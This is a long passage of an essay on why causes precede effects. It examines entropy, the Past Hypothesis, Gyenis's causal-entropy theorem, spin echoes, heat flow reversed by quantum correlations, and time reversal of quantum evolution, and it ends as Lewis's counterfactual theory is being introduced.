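# Entropy increase, the direction of causation, and time-symmetric quantum processes

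## What has to be explained when we say that causes come before effects?

The direction of causation is the direction in time from a cause to its effect. In every case observed, at least among large-scale events, it matches the direction from past to future. The causes of a plane crash, for example, all come before the crash. Fernandes, in *The Temporal Asymmetry of Causation*, treats this match as a contingent fact that needs an explanation. The explanation is hard to find because the basic laws of physics barely distinguish past from future. Many physicists and philosophers think the direction of causation has the same source as the second law of thermodynamics, by which heat flows from hot things to cold ones and smoke spreads through a room but doesn't collect again. Others look for its source in the standpoint of agents, in a ban on contradictions, or in a basic direction of nature.

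Gyenis (2026), in *The Causal Second Law*, illustrates most of the problem with an everyday case. A burning match lands among flammable material on the floor of a house, and an hour later the house has burned down. If someone had stamped out the match, the house would still be standing. But whether the owner then bulldozes the ruins, rebuilds or walks away makes no difference to whether the match fell. So the fire depends on the match, but not vice versa. Yet both belong to one chain of molecular collisions and chemical reactions, and the laws of physics would allow every step of that chain to run in reverse.

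### Reversible laws

Laws are time-reversal invariant if they allow the reversed version of any process they allow. Gyenis illustrates the property with two identical boxes of gas. The gas in box A starts in some exact arrangement of positions and velocities, its microstate, and bounces around for a while. Now suppose the gas in box B happens to start where the gas in A ended up, with every molecule in the same place but every velocity pointing the opposite way. Wait equally long, and the molecules in B retrace the whole path and arrive at A's starting positions, moving backwards. In symbols, let $U_t$ carry a microstate forward by $t$ seconds and let $T$ flip all the velocities. Then for every starting microstate $p_0$,

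$$T^{-1}\,U_t\,T\,U_t\,p_0 = p_0 .$$

A film of box B is the film of box A run backwards, and Newton's laws fit both films equally well.

The symmetry is not perfect in nature. Some processes governed by the weak nuclear force do violate it, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thermodynamic Asymmetry in Time* notes, these violations don't appear to be responsible for thermodynamic behaviour. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) comes to the same verdict: the known laws do contain a time asymmetry, and it is the wrong one to account for cooling coffee. (Quantum theory needs its own definition of reversal, and its treatment of measurement raises a separate dispute.)

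In 1912–13, Bertrand Russell called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age" and proposed dropping the notion of cause from philosophy. One of his reasons was that the equations of physics let you calculate earlier states from later ones just as well as later from earlier. Stephen Hawking argued similarly much later that if state A evolves into state B, one could just as well say that B caused A. In *The Time-Asymmetry of Causation*, Price and Weslake respond by asking whether, if there is no directed causation, we are free to profit from yesterday's horse race. We obviously aren't, and whatever prevents us would still do so if we stopped using the word "cause".

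### Entropy and the Past Hypothesis

Thermodynamics is the obvious place to look for a physical difference between past and future, since its processes run in one direction. The standard explanation goes back to Ludwig Boltzmann and is based on counting microscopic states.

A macrostate is a coarse description of a system, such as its temperature and volume, which many exact microstates fit. Take four numbered particles in a box and record only how many are in the left half. There are sixteen ways to place them. Just one puts all four on the left, while six give an even split. Boltzmann's entropy for a macrostate is

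$$S = k \log W,$$

where $W$ is the number of microstates that fit it, $k$ is a constant and the logarithm is the natural one. So the all-left macrostate has entropy $k \log 1 = 0$, and the even split has $k \log 6$, about $1.8k$. With a hundred particles there is still only one way to have them all on the left, against roughly $10^{29}$ ways to split them evenly. A box of real gas holds something like $10^{23}$ particles. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so for a real gas physicists replace the count with a volume in phase space, an abstract space in which a single point gives the position and momentum of every particle.

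Entropy measures the number of possibilities, not untidiness, so it can increase even as a system comes to look more orderly. *Entropy and Frenesy* (2026) gives the example of gas clumping into stars and galaxies. As the gas falls together, gravitational energy turns into motion, and fast particles have far more possible momenta, so the entropy goes up.

In Boltzmann's explanation of the second law, a gas squeezed into one corner of its container occupies a tiny region of its phase space. Nearly all the microstates in that region evolve into the enormous region that corresponds to a uniformly spread gas.

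Josef Loschmidt, Boltzmann's teacher and colleague, raised the reversibility objection in the 1870s. If all the velocities in a gas that has just spread out were reversed, the gas would collect in the corner again, so for every history in which entropy rises, the laws allow one in which it falls. He first directed the objection at Boltzmann's earlier H-theorem, which was supposed to prove that entropy must always increase. Reversible laws alone cannot prove this. Boltzmann replied in 1877 with a comparison to the game of lotto, in a passage that NYU gives in translation. He argued that any particular uniform arrangement is as improbable as any particular lopsided one, and that uniformity is more likely only because there are so many more uniform arrangements. *Boltzmann's reply to the Loschmidt paradox* (2021), a commented translation, acknowledges that his imprecise language and unproven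 assumptions have baffled many readers, but finds the essentials of a correct account in the text.

The counting argument survives the objection as a claim about what is likely, but it applies equally to the past and the future. If a glass of water holds a half-melted ice cube at noon, the great majority of the microstates that fit what is in the glass lead to a smaller cube at ten past twelve. Because the laws are reversible, the great majority also come from a smaller cube at ten to twelve. By that reasoning, the cube probably formed by itself out of lukewarm water. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this is worse than the laws allowing something that never happens, which is common, because here the statistics lead to a false prediction about the past.

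We can get rid of the false prediction either by adopting laws that are not time-reversal invariant or by adding a fact about how things started. The philosopher David Albert adds the fact that the universe began in a macrostate of very low entropy, which he calls the Past Hypothesis, a phrase borrowed from Richard Feynman. His full account, which Ismael sets out in *Causation in a Physical World*, has three parts. The laws of motion determine which histories are possible. A statistical postulate assigns probabilities to the microstates that fit a given macrostate. The Past Hypothesis then rules out every history that did not begin with low entropy. Only the Past Hypothesis treats past and future differently, so all of the asymmetry must come from it. The ice cube was bigger at ten to twelve because somebody took it from a freezer, the freezer ran on fuel or sunlight, and so on back to a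 time when the universe was much further from equilibrium than it is now.

The postulate has critics. Roger Penrose calculated that a beginning of the required kind is extremely improbable by the standard measure, and people disagree about whether that calls for an explanation or whether the hypothesis can stand as a law. John Earman has argued that nobody can state it properly in general relativity. Another worry is that a universe could start with low entropy and still contain no coffee cup that ever cools, so the step from the whole universe to small systems needs a separate argument. Ismael reports David Wallace's view that the explanation depends on the uniformity or randomness of the early universe and not on its entropy as such. In a model by Sean Carroll and Jennifer Chen, entropy has no upper limit and new universes keep branching off from old ones, so a special beginning is unnecessary.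 Still, most people in the debate accept that some asymmetric boundary condition is needed, and they argue about its form.

### Causation, influence and records

The claim that the past is fixed and the future is open combines several facts, and explaining one may not explain the others.

One thing to explain is the asymmetry of causation itself. When a match sets fire to a house, it causes the fire even if the house is empty and nobody ever learns of it. Another is the asymmetry of influence, which concerns what agents can do. We can affect later events by acting now, but apparently not earlier ones. A third concerns records. An investigator can tell from char marks where the fire began, but inspecting the house the day before would not have revealed traces of the coming fire in anything like that detail. Fernandes distinguishes causation from records in this way, and adds that we explain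 events by what came before them and deliberate only about what comes after.

We can know about an event without being able to influence it. An almanac gives the date of next year's eclipse about as reliably as the date of last year's, and nobody can change either. Causation is also broader than human influence, since it includes events that people play no part in, such as the explosion of a star.

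There are also reasons to think the three have a common root. *Taming Entanglement* (2025) attributes much, if not all, of the time asymmetry we observe mainly to the low-entropy early universe, and its discussion includes the sense that the past is fixed. Ismael (2023), in *Reflections on the asymmetry of causation*, derives both records and influence from the Past Hypothesis and calls them flip sides of one another. For example, footprints on a beach are both an effect of someone's walk and a record of it, and on Ismael's account these are two descriptions of the same thing. That may well be right, but it needs an argument, and we can't make that argument if we already use the word "past" as though the three were one.

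### Two tests for a cause

Asking whether causation has a direction requires a way to distinguish causation from mere correlation. Researchers in this field mainly use two tests.

In David Lewis's 1973 version of the counterfactual test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) presents, one actual event causally depends on another, distinct event if it would not have occurred without that other event. The match passes this test. Lewis rules out "backtracking" reasoning, which infers that the past would have been different if a later event had been different. Suppose the smoke alarm went off before the roof fell in. Backtracking would make the alarm a cause of the collapse, on the grounds that if the alarm had been silent, there would have been no fire and the roof would have held. Lewis instead holds the past fixed until just before the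 alarm sounded, then changes only the alarm. The fire still burns and the roof still falls, so the collapse does not depend on the alarm.

Holding the past fixed seems to assume the direction of causation, so Lewis tried to derive the fixed past from a neutral rule about which imagined worlds are most like ours. Removing the match takes only one small violation of the laws of nature if everything before it stays the same, but a great many if everything after it does, because the char, the ash, the smoke and the neighbour's memory would all have to appear without it. Later events are full of traces of earlier ones, and Lewis thought the reverse was rare. He admitted that he did not know how to connect this asymmetry with entropy.

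The test is known to fail when there is a backup cause. If a second arsonist was waiting with a lighter in case the match went out, the house would have burned anyway, even though the match caused the fire. Lewis dealt with such cases by tracing a chain of dependence from the match to the first flames, and from those flames to the rest of the fire.

The other test uses intervention, which means setting one variable from outside a system to see which other variables change. Ismael explains the need for it with the example of smoker's breath. Smoking and smoker's breath are both correlated with cancer, but only smoking causes it, and correlations alone don't show this. Interventions do, because they make a variable independent of its usual causes. If a coin toss decided whose breath was freshened with a mint, the cancer rate would stay the same. In the framework of Judea Pearl and others, one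 variable is a direct cause of another, relative to a chosen set, if some intervention on the first changes the value or probability of the second while all the other variables in the set stay fixed.

An intervention does not have to be the act of an agent. A gust of wind that blows out the match works as well as a boot, provided the gust is unconnected to anything else that might start or stop a fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* contrasts this approach with an older theory, proposed by Peter Menzies and Huw Price in 1993, that defined causes through the free actions of agents.

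People usually define an intervention as a break with a variable's *past* causes, which again assumes the direction of causation from the start. The mathematics also allows us to cut a variable off from its future, vary it, and ask whether anything earlier changes. Pearl concluded that the direction comes from how we divide the world into what we set and what we observe. Ismael calls this incomplete and misleading, because the backward question has a definite answer in a world with a low-entropy past, where nothing earlier changes on a large scale.

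### Why a definition will not do

David Hume made it true by definition that causes come before effects. In the *Treatise*, as reproduced by Hume Texts Online, he defines a cause as an object "precedent and contiguous to another", where similar objects always stand in the same relations. The second of his *Rules by which to judge of causes and effects* is that the cause must be prior to the effect. On this view, contiguity and regular succession are all there is in the world, and "cause" is our label for the earlier member of the pair, so we don't need to explain further why causes come first.

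One objection is that this rules out backward causation by definition. Physicists have seriously proposed theories in which influences run backwards in time, and general relativity has solutions in which a traveller could return to an earlier moment. Perhaps none of these describes our world, but they don't seem to be contradictions in terms.

The more damaging complaint is that the definition settles too little. Price and Weslake imagine holding a ticket for a lottery that was drawn yesterday but whose result hasn't been announced. Why is it absurd to do something now to make it likelier that our number came up? Hume can say that nothing we do now would count as a *cause* of yesterday's draw. But if some action today regularly went with having won yesterday, we would gladly perform it, whether or not it counted as a cause. Michael Dummett made the same point in 1954, arguing that we need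 to explain why we cannot use such regularities in the way we use the ones that run forwards in time.

Fernandes compares the order of cause and effect with the rule about which side of the road to drive on. Swedes drive on the right by convention, and they used to drive on the left. If the order of cause and effect were a convention of that sort, we should be able to switch it too, and start making plans to affect the past. We can't, so the convention, if it is one, rests on a fact that it does not explain. Price and Weslake demand that every account of why causes come first also help to explain why we act for the sake of later ends and not earlier ones.

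### What "entropy explains it" could mean

Entropy is the leading candidate for that missing fact. *Causality in Physics* (2026) states the usual claim that causality emerges from time-symmetric laws, a low-entropy past and a coarse description of large systems that are out of equilibrium. This claim can be read in at least three ways, each of which depends on different evidence.

On the most literal reading, entropy rises along each causal chain, and the effect is the end with more of it. A fire that burns down a house fits this reading. A genuine cause whose effect has lower entropy would refute it. Water in a freezer loses entropy as it turns to ice, but a defender can reply by also counting the kitchen, which gains more entropy than the water loses because the compressor warms it. Causes that produce almost no entropy are harder for the defender to explain. When one billiard ball sets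 another rolling in a nearly perfect collision, the impact causes the motion, but if entropy has stayed level, a rise in entropy cannot be what makes the impact the cause. Even if the reading is true, it may not explain why causes come before effects. Gyenis proves a careful version for causes that almost always lead to their effects, but argues that it gives no arrow of time by itself, since the same result would hold for a cause that came after its effect.

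On a different reading, which makes no claim about individual chains, the low-entropy beginning of the universe fixes the direction of influence. Given that beginning and the present macrostate, a small change now makes a large difference to the future but not to the past. In Ismael's version, the present macrostate screens off the past, so that what we do now is statistically independent of what happened earlier. A counterexample would be a case where a tiny present change goes with a visible difference in the past, however low the entropy was at the beginning. Mathias Frisch thinks he has found one in a gas that started in either the left or the right chamber of a container and has since spread through both. The microstates that came from the left may differ only minutely from those that came from the right. Price and Weslake test the reading differently, by imagining a low-entropy condition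 at the *end* of the universe. If a low-entropy beginning prevents us from affecting the past, a low-entropy end should prevent us from affecting the future. They doubt that it would, and if they are right, the Past Hypothesis does not explain why we cannot affect the past.

The most modest reading gives entropy only a supporting role. Creatures that store memories and act on them can exist only where entropy is rising, and the direction of causation is relative to their point of view, much as the left side of a street is relative to the direction someone is walking. Agents that existed without any rise in entropy would count against the first claim. The second would fail if someone could find the asymmetry in the world without referring to agents. Ismael claims to have done this. In her account, the large-scale asymmetry comes first, and agents emerge to exploit it. A forest fire that lightning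 started long before there were any people is a good test of the second claim. If causal direction depends on point of view, then the lightning caused the fire, and not the other way round, only from the point of view of deliberators who appeared hundreds of millions of years later.

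## Does entropy have to rise from every cause to its effect?

The literal reading, that every effect has more entropy than its cause, fits most of the causal processes people notice. Gyenis's theorem explains why, though it allows entropy to stay constant. But in some laboratory systems, the effect has less entropy than the cause by an ordinary measure.

### Counting the states of a cause and its effect

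Suppose that a burning match among flammable material always leads to a burned-down house. Many microstates fit the description of the match, and each must evolve into a microstate that fits the description of the burned-down house. Under reversible laws, two different microstates never evolve into the same one, so at least as many microstates must fit the burned-down house as fit the match.

A real system has infinitely many microstates, so Gyenis compares volumes in phase space instead of numbers. He assumes that every description in an everyday or scientific vocabulary corresponds to a set of microstates. He also assumes that the laws can move such a set around and change its shape, but never its volume. Liouville's theorem guarantees this for the conservative systems of classical mechanics and electrodynamics. A cause is *robust* if almost all of its microstates evolve into microstates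 of the effect after some characteristic time $t^*$, where "almost all" means that the exceptions have zero volume. Let $m$ stand for volume, $C$ for the microstates of the cause, $E$ for those of the effect, and $U_{t^*}C$ for the place where the laws have carried $C$ after $t^*$. Then

$$m(C) = m(U_{t^*}C) = m(U_{t^*}C \cap E) \le m(E).$$

The first step holds because the laws preserve volume, the second because the cause is robust, and the last because a part of $E$ cannot be bigger than $E$. Gyenis calls the volume of a description its causal entropy, so his result is that causal entropy cannot fall from a robust cause to its effect. Taking the logarithm of this volume and multiplying by $k$ would give Boltzmann's entropy. The core of the argument goes back to the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who applied it to reproducible experiments in 1965.

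Entropy must rise when separate causes can each produce the same effect. Suppose phase space is a grid of equal cells and the match takes up a 2 × 2 block. The burned-down house needs at least four cells, and if it has exactly four, entropy stays level. If a lit lighter, which takes up four other cells, also burns the house down within the hour, all eight cells must end up inside the effect. The effect then has at least eight cells, so entropy has at least doubled whichever of the two started the fire. In Gyenis's drawing, the effect is a 6 × 6 block of 36 cells. Most effects we have words for can come about in several ways. A house can also burn down because of a short circuit or a flamethrower.

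Entropy can also rise because our vocabulary doesn't match the physics. The region that the 36 cells of the burned-down house came from an hour earlier may have an outline too winding for any ordinary description to fit. Any robust cause we can describe is then smaller than that region. A finer vocabulary reduces the difference, and one as fine as the underlying physics eliminates it. So the rise is relative to a set of descriptions, although Gyenis stresses that it doesn't depend on what any agent knows or believes.

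A match doesn't always burn down the house, because it may go out or a fire engine may arrive in time. If only half of the match's four cells lead to a burned-down house, the effect needs just two cells, and entropy could fall. Entropy can still rise if the effect has other possible causes. If the match and the lighter each succeed in 51 per cent of their four cells, the effect must hold 2 × 0.51 × 4 = 4.08 cells, slightly more than either cause has. Entropy therefore typically rises from an unreliable cause to its effect, but it doesn't have to.

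Loschmidt's objection does not refute the theorem. If we reverse every velocity in a burned-down house that a match set on fire, the house will return to its unburned state. But only four of the 36 cells in the drawing came from the match, so only one in nine of the reversed cells would lead back to it. The reversed burned-down house is therefore not a robust cause of the reversed match. Freezers don't refute the theorem either, because it applies only to isolated systems. Gyenis is willing to count the states of the whole solar system if nothing smaller is isolated enough.

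### Why the theorem gives no arrow of time

Gyenis distinguishes four asymmetries that are easy to run together:

1. A cause comes before its effect.
2. A cause leads to its effect.
3. Entropy does not fall as time passes.
4. Entropy does not fall from cause to effect.

He uses the second to identify the cause as whichever of two states determines the other. The fourth then follows from the preservation of volume, but the first and third do not.

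The grid shows why. Suppose a state at noon has 36 cells, four of which evolve into a four-cell state at one o'clock while the other 32 go elsewhere. The noon state doesn't determine the later state, but the later state determines the noon state, because every microstate in it came from there. By Gyenis's criterion, the later state is therefore the cause. Entropy rises from cause to effect, from 4 cells to 36, as the theorem requires, even though it falls between noon and one o'clock.

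Gyenis finds that, except in trivial cases, causes come before their effects if and only if causal entropy does not fall over time. Each claim therefore implies the other, but the theorem proves neither. He uses this to challenge accounts such as Carlo Rovelli's, which derive the direction of causation from the increase of entropy. Such an account must first establish independently that entropy increases over time.

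Being able to work out an earlier state from a later one doesn't seem enough to make the later state a cause. Char marks of a certain kind reliably show that there was a fire, but nobody thinks they caused it. The test of intervention explains why, since scorching a wall with a blowtorch today doesn't produce a fire last week. Gyenis's criterion doesn't include this test, and he acknowledges that his approach so far has no principled way to tell determination of the future from determination of the past. This is a gap in the approach, but it also means that the direction of causation has to come from something other than counting states.

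### Effects with no more entropy than their causes

A frictionless pendulum swings from its left end to its right end in half a period, and back again in another half. The states at the two ends have equal volume and each is a robust cause of the other, so the theorem gives no reason to treat them differently. Yet holding the pendulum at the left end at noon changes its position a second later but not a second earlier. Real pendulums lose a little energy to friction, but the causal difference doesn't fade as the friction gets smaller.

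A defender of the entropy account can point out that the person holding the pendulum is producing plenty of entropy. But this appeals to a different and more promising theory, in which the entropy that matters is in the surroundings and not in the step from cause to effect.

One natural measure of entropy falls during a spin echo, an effect Erwin Hahn discovered in 1950. Many atomic nuclei behave like tiny magnets. In a strong magnetic field, a pulse of radio waves can tip them so that they all point sideways in the same direction and rotate together around the field. Their rotation produces a signal in a nearby coil. Because the field is slightly stronger in some places than in others, some nuclei rotate faster, and they fan out until they point in all directions and the signal disappears. The sample then looks permanently disordered.

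Now wait a time $t$ after the first pulse and apply another pulse that turns every nucleus over. A nucleus whose rotation is faster than average by $\delta$ has got ahead by an angle $\delta t$, and the pulse changes this to $-\delta t$. Over the next interval $t$ it gains $\delta t$ again, so the total is

$$-\delta t + \delta t = 0.$$

This holds whatever $\delta$ is, so at time $2t$ all the nuclei line up and the signal comes back. Similarly, if runners set off together on a circular track, spread out, and turned round when a whistle blew, they would all reach the starting line at the same moment.

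If we define the sample's macrostate by its total magnetisation, its entropy rises while the nuclear spins fan out and falls between the second pulse and the echo. The second pulse causes the echo, since omitting the pulse prevents the echo and delaying the pulse delays it. The sample therefore has higher entropy at the time of the cause than at the time of its later effect.

This doesn't refute Gyenis's theorem, because "scattered nuclei followed by a pulse" is not a robust cause of an echo. In nearly all the microstates with no total magnetisation, the nuclei would stay scattered after the pulse. Only nuclei that were aligned at the right earlier moment line up again. A robust cause has to include that history, and no more microstates fit this narrower description than fit the aligned state. So entropy falls if we describe the nuclei only as scattered, and stays level if we include their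 history.

Physicists have generalised the idea as the Loschmidt echo. *Time-Reversal and Reversible Dynamics in Cavity QED for Quantum Metrology* (2026) defines this as letting a quantum system evolve, trying to undo the evolution with a second one, and measuring how closely the system returns to its initial state. *Time reversal of complex evolution on a quantum computer* (2026) proposes a protocol for reversing the chaotic evolution of about a hundred qubits, the two-level units of a quantum computer. The protocol tolerates small imperfections in the operations, but inverting a single qubit spoils the reversal of the whole system. Even when the protocol works, the experimenter acts before the system recovers its initial state.

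### Heat that flows from cold to hot

The second law depends on a condition that usually goes unstated. When a hot body touches a cold one, heat flows to the cold one provided that the two were not already correlated. We normally take this for granted by assuming initial independence, which means that systems that have not yet interacted are statistically independent of one another.

Mutual information measures how far two systems are from independence. For systems $A$ and $B$ it is

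$$I = S_A + S_B - S_{AB},$$

where $S_A$ and $S_B$ are their separate entropies and $S_{AB}$ is the entropy of the pair. For example, two fair coins that always land the same way have entropy $\ln 2$ each, and the pair also has only $\ln 2$, so $I = \ln 2$. If the coins are independent, $I = 0$. For a quantum system the entropy is $S(\rho) = -\mathrm{Tr}\,\rho\ln\rho$, where the density matrix $\rho$ plays the part of a probability distribution.

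Micadei, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Reversing the direction of heat flow using quantum correlations*, give a bound on the heat that two such systems can exchange. Each system starts in a thermal state of its own,

$$\rho_i = \frac{e^{-\beta_i H_i}}{Z_i}, \qquad i = A, B,$$

where $\beta_i = 1/kT_i$ is the inverse temperature (so a hot system has a small $\beta$), $H_i$ is the energy operator and $Z_i$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The pair as a whole may be correlated in any way that leaves these separate states unchanged. Let $\rho_i'$ be the state of system $i$ after the exchange. The relative entropy

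$$D_i = \mathrm{Tr}\,\rho_i'(\ln\rho_i' - \ln\rho_i)$$

measures how far $\rho_i'$ is from $\rho_i$, and it is never negative. Putting in the thermal state gives

$$D_i = -S(\rho_i') + \beta_i E_i' + \ln Z_i,$$

where $E_i'$ is the final mean energy. The same expression evaluated at the start must be zero, because a state is no distance from itself. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$D_i = \beta_i Q_i - \Delta S_i \ge 0,$$

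where $Q_i$ is the heat that system $i$ receives. Adding the results for $A$ and $B$ gives

$$\beta_A Q_A + \beta_B Q_B \ge \Delta S_A + \Delta S_B.$$

The pair is isolated, so $S_{AB}$ does not change and the right-hand side is just $\Delta I$. Energy is conserved, so $Q_B = -Q_A$. Therefore

$$(\beta_A - \beta_B)\,Q_A \ge \Delta I.$$

Let $A$ be the hotter system, so that $\beta_A - \beta_B$ is negative. If the systems start out independent, $I$ begins at zero and cannot fall. The left-hand side then cannot be negative, so $Q_A$ cannot be positive, and the hot system cannot gain heat. This is the ordinary second law. If the systems start out correlated, $I$ can fall, and the bound allows the hot system to gain as much as $|\Delta I|/(\beta_B - \beta_A)$ in heat, with the reversed flow using up their correlations.

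The bound permits a reversed flow, but whether one happens depends on the interaction and the kind of correlation. Micadei and colleagues produced a reversed flow between the nuclei of a hydrogen atom and a carbon-13 atom in the same chloroform molecule. They dissolved 50 mg of chloroform in acetone, dilute enough that each molecule acted as a separate pair, and put the sample in a magnet of about 11.75 tesla. Radio pulses and field gradients prepared the two nuclei at different effective temperatures, with the hydrogen hotter. In the correlated run, their thermal energies were 4.30 and 3.66 peV (1 peV is $10^{-12}$ electronvolts), equivalent to roughly 50 and 42 billionths of a degree above absolute zero. These temperatures describe only how the nuclei were distributed over their two effective energy levels, and the liquid itself was much warmer.

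The team then used further pulses to make the nuclei exchange energy for up to 2.32 milliseconds, and reconstructed the joint state at 22 durations. Outside disturbances take far longer than this to matter in the sample, so each pair was effectively isolated. In the uncorrelated run, the hot nucleus cooled and the cold one warmed. In the correlated run, the hot nucleus gained energy and the cold one lost it. To maximise this reversal, the team had set the correlation strength to −0.19, about as large as the two temperatures allow. The correlations were weakest at about 1.05 milliseconds and returned to their original level by about 2.1 milliseconds. After that, the net transfer was in the usual direction.

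*Experimental verification of quantum heat exchange fluctuation relation* (2018), by a second group, had reported a similar reversal, in which adding correlations to the initial state of a nuclear-spin system made heat flow from cold to hot. The effect may also occur in systems larger than a pair, since Micadei and colleagues report it in simulations of a spin in contact with a larger group of spins. How the effect scales with system size is an open question.

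The second law still holds for the pair as a whole. One can think of the experiment as a refrigerator that runs on correlations instead of electricity. In *Generalized laws of thermodynamics in the presence of correlations*, Bera, Riera and colleagues (2017) redefine heat to account for the information shared between systems, and the apparent violations disappear. But the sum of the two separate entropies, which we would normally use as the total for two bodies in contact, did fall as the correlations were used up.

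Micadei and colleagues conclude that the arrow of time is relative, depending on the choice of initial conditions. This fairly describes the thermal arrow, but the causal order stayed the same. The experimenters prepared the correlation first, and whether they did so affected which way the heat later flowed. Letting the nuclei interact for one millisecond instead of two did not change their initial state. If the direction of causation followed the direction of heat flow within each system, it should have reversed in the correlated run, and there is no sign that it did. The entropy of the magnet, the electronics and the people in the room was rising as usual, so an account that relies on entropy increase in the wider surroundings is unaffected.

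### Reversing quantum evolution

Two papers from 2026 drew headlines about time running backwards. One, *Reshaping the Quantum Arrow of Time* (García-Pintos, Liu and Gorshkov, 2025), is by physicists at Los Alamos, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the University of Maryland. They first released it as a preprint, and according to Scientific American it appeared in *Physical Review X* on 19 February 2026. It uses theory and simulation to study a quantum system under continuous, gentle measurement.

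Measurement of this kind nudges the system at random while producing a noisy record $r$ of some quantity $A$. The system could also pass through the same states in the opposite order with the signs of the record flipped, and no law forbids it. But the two films are not equally likely. In the forward film the record tends to agree with the system's state, and in the reversed film it tends to disagree. If $P_F$ and $P_B$ are the probabilities of the forward and reversed films, then

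$$\ln\frac{P_F}{P_B} = \frac{2}{\tau}\int_0^T r_t\,\langle A\rangle_t\,dt,$$

where $\langle A\rangle_t$ is the expected value of $A$ at time $t$, $T$ is the length of the run and $\tau$ is larger for gentler measurements. A positive value means that the run looks forward, and a negative one that it looks backward. Researchers have measured this arrow in the laboratory, on a superconducting qubit, in *Characterizing a statistical arrow of time in quantum measurement dynamics* (2018).

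García-Pintos and colleagues worked out exactly which force would push the system in the same way as each random nudge. A controller who knows the starting state and the record so far can apply this force multiplied by some factor $X$. With $X = -1$ it cancels the effect of the measurement. For the qubit they study, the average of the logarithm is approximately

$$\frac{T}{2\tau}(3 + X),$$

so the arrow vanishes at $X = -3$ and points backward below that. They simulated a million runs for each of several settings, with $T = \tau$. The average was 1.52 without feedback, −0.02 at $X = -3$ and −0.52 at $X = -4$.

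The threshold reflects the causal order. The reversed process already resembles a forward one at $X = -2$, but García-Pintos and colleagues explain that making the arrow vanish takes stronger feedback because the measurement output is "still causally generated from the forward one". The controller has to read each result before responding to it. They compare this to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that lowers the entropy of a gas by watching the molecules and acting on what it sees. An ordinary forward causal process, measuring and then pushing, produces the reversed statistics. A follow-up paper, *The Feedback Hamiltonian is the Score Function* (2026), gives −2 as the threshold instead.

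The other paper, *Time Running Backwards, and Where It Stops* (Aharonov and Elitzur, November 2026), is about how far back a quantum system could be made to go. It describes a thought experiment with a sealed cell that contains excited atoms that have begun to decay, the light they emit and walls that absorb it. The experimenter puts the cell into a superposition of two places where clocks run at slightly different rates, such as two heights above the ground. The experimenter then recombines the two branches and uses postselection, keeping only the runs in which a final measurement gives a chosen result. Starr (2026), in *Physicists Find a Mathematical Limit to Making Time Run Backward*, gives an example of what would count as success. If 80 of 100 atoms were still excited when they went in, and more than 80 are excited when they come out, some of the decay has been undone.

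In the selected runs, the cell behaves as if the elapsed time were a weighted average of the times in the branches. The weights add up to one, but some can be negative. For example, with clock rates of 1 and 0.9 and weights of −19 and 20, the effective rate is −19 + 18 = −1, so the cell evolves backwards. Real clock rates differ by far less, so reversing the evolution this way requires enormous weights. For heights a metre apart, an effective rate of −1 would occur in fewer than one run in $10^{33}$.

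The method works only as long as the state of the cell's contents gives no way to distinguish the branches. An atom and the light it emits have a wide spread of energies, which makes their state sensitive to tiny differences in elapsed time, and postselection magnifies those differences. Aharonov and Elitzur calculate that two branches can undo only about a femtosecond ($10^{-15}$ seconds) of the decay of an atom radiating into free space. In that time, the light has barely moved a wavelength away. Undoing a nanosecond would take around a million branches, and the chance of success shrinks exponentially as the reversal goes further back.

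They conclude that the obstacle is the spread of energies, not entropy, since a system in a single, perfectly known quantum state would fail just as badly if its energies were spread as widely. The same wide spread also makes the emission irreversible. Over all the runs, kept and discarded, exactly the expected number of atoms decay. On one of the two interpretations they offer, nothing goes backwards even in the kept runs, because every branch evolves forwards and the branches add up to something that looks like an earlier state.

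### Entropy production as a sign of causation

Entropy can still be useful evidence of causation. In *Reconciling Causality and Non-Equilibrium Thermodynamics with Hamiltonian Causal Models* (June 2026), Rancati, Welling and Locatello develop a method for detecting causes from entropy. In their models, each observed variable interacts with the others and with its own unobserved heat bath. An intervention changes the forces on a variable over time but not the laws of motion. One variable has a causal effect on another if two interventions on the first lead to different probabilities for the whole path of the second.

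Entropy production here is the logarithm of the ratio between a path's probability and that of its reversal, much like the arrow of time for the monitored qubit. If changing the intervention on $X$ changes the average entropy production along the path of $Y$, then the probabilities of $Y$'s paths must also have changed, because the average depends only on them. $X$ therefore has a causal effect on $Y$.

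Entropy production can reveal effects that cruder measures miss. In one simulation, Rancati and colleagues drove a chain of oscillators to the same final setting along two different routes. The average final position was the same within the margin of error (difference −0.012, 95 per cent interval −0.037 to 0.012), but the entropy production differed by −0.366. In another simulation, they applied the same two pulses in opposite orders. The summed response was again the same within the margin of error, but the entropy production differed by −0.417.

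A difference in entropy production between two interventions shows that the choice of intervention has an effect, but equal entropy production doesn't show that it has none. For example, pushing a particle at rest in the middle of a symmetric trap to the left or to the right clearly affects where it goes. But the two sets of paths are mirror images, so they produce the same entropy, and comparing their entropy production would not reveal the effect. Entropy production also doesn't have to be higher when a cause is present, because a difference in either direction is enough.

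Rancati and colleagues write that cause and effect arise from the irreversibility of thermodynamics. But they define a causal effect in terms of interventions and path probabilities, without mentioning entropy. In deriving the second law, they also assume that the system and its heat baths are independent at the start of a run. They don't assume this at the end, when the interaction will generally have correlated the system with the baths.

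## How could a low-entropy beginning put the past beyond our influence?

Entropy doesn't have to rise from each cause to its effect, so anyone who wants to explain the direction of causation by entropy has to look beyond individual causal chains. The main proposal is that the universe's low-entropy beginning lets our actions make a visible difference to the future but not to the past. Lewis's 1979 theory had much the same aim but didn't use entropy, and the way it fails explains why later philosophers did.

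### Small miracles

On Lewis's theory, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C happens in whichever possible world with A is most like ours. The theory therefore has to say which similarities count. Kit Fine objected in 1975 that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would surely have been a war, yet a world where he presses it and the launch system fails is far more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replied with a ranking of similarities that treats past and future alike. In order of importance, a world is more like ours if it avoids large, widespread violations of our laws of nature, which he called miracles, if it matches our world exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and if it avoids small, local miracles.

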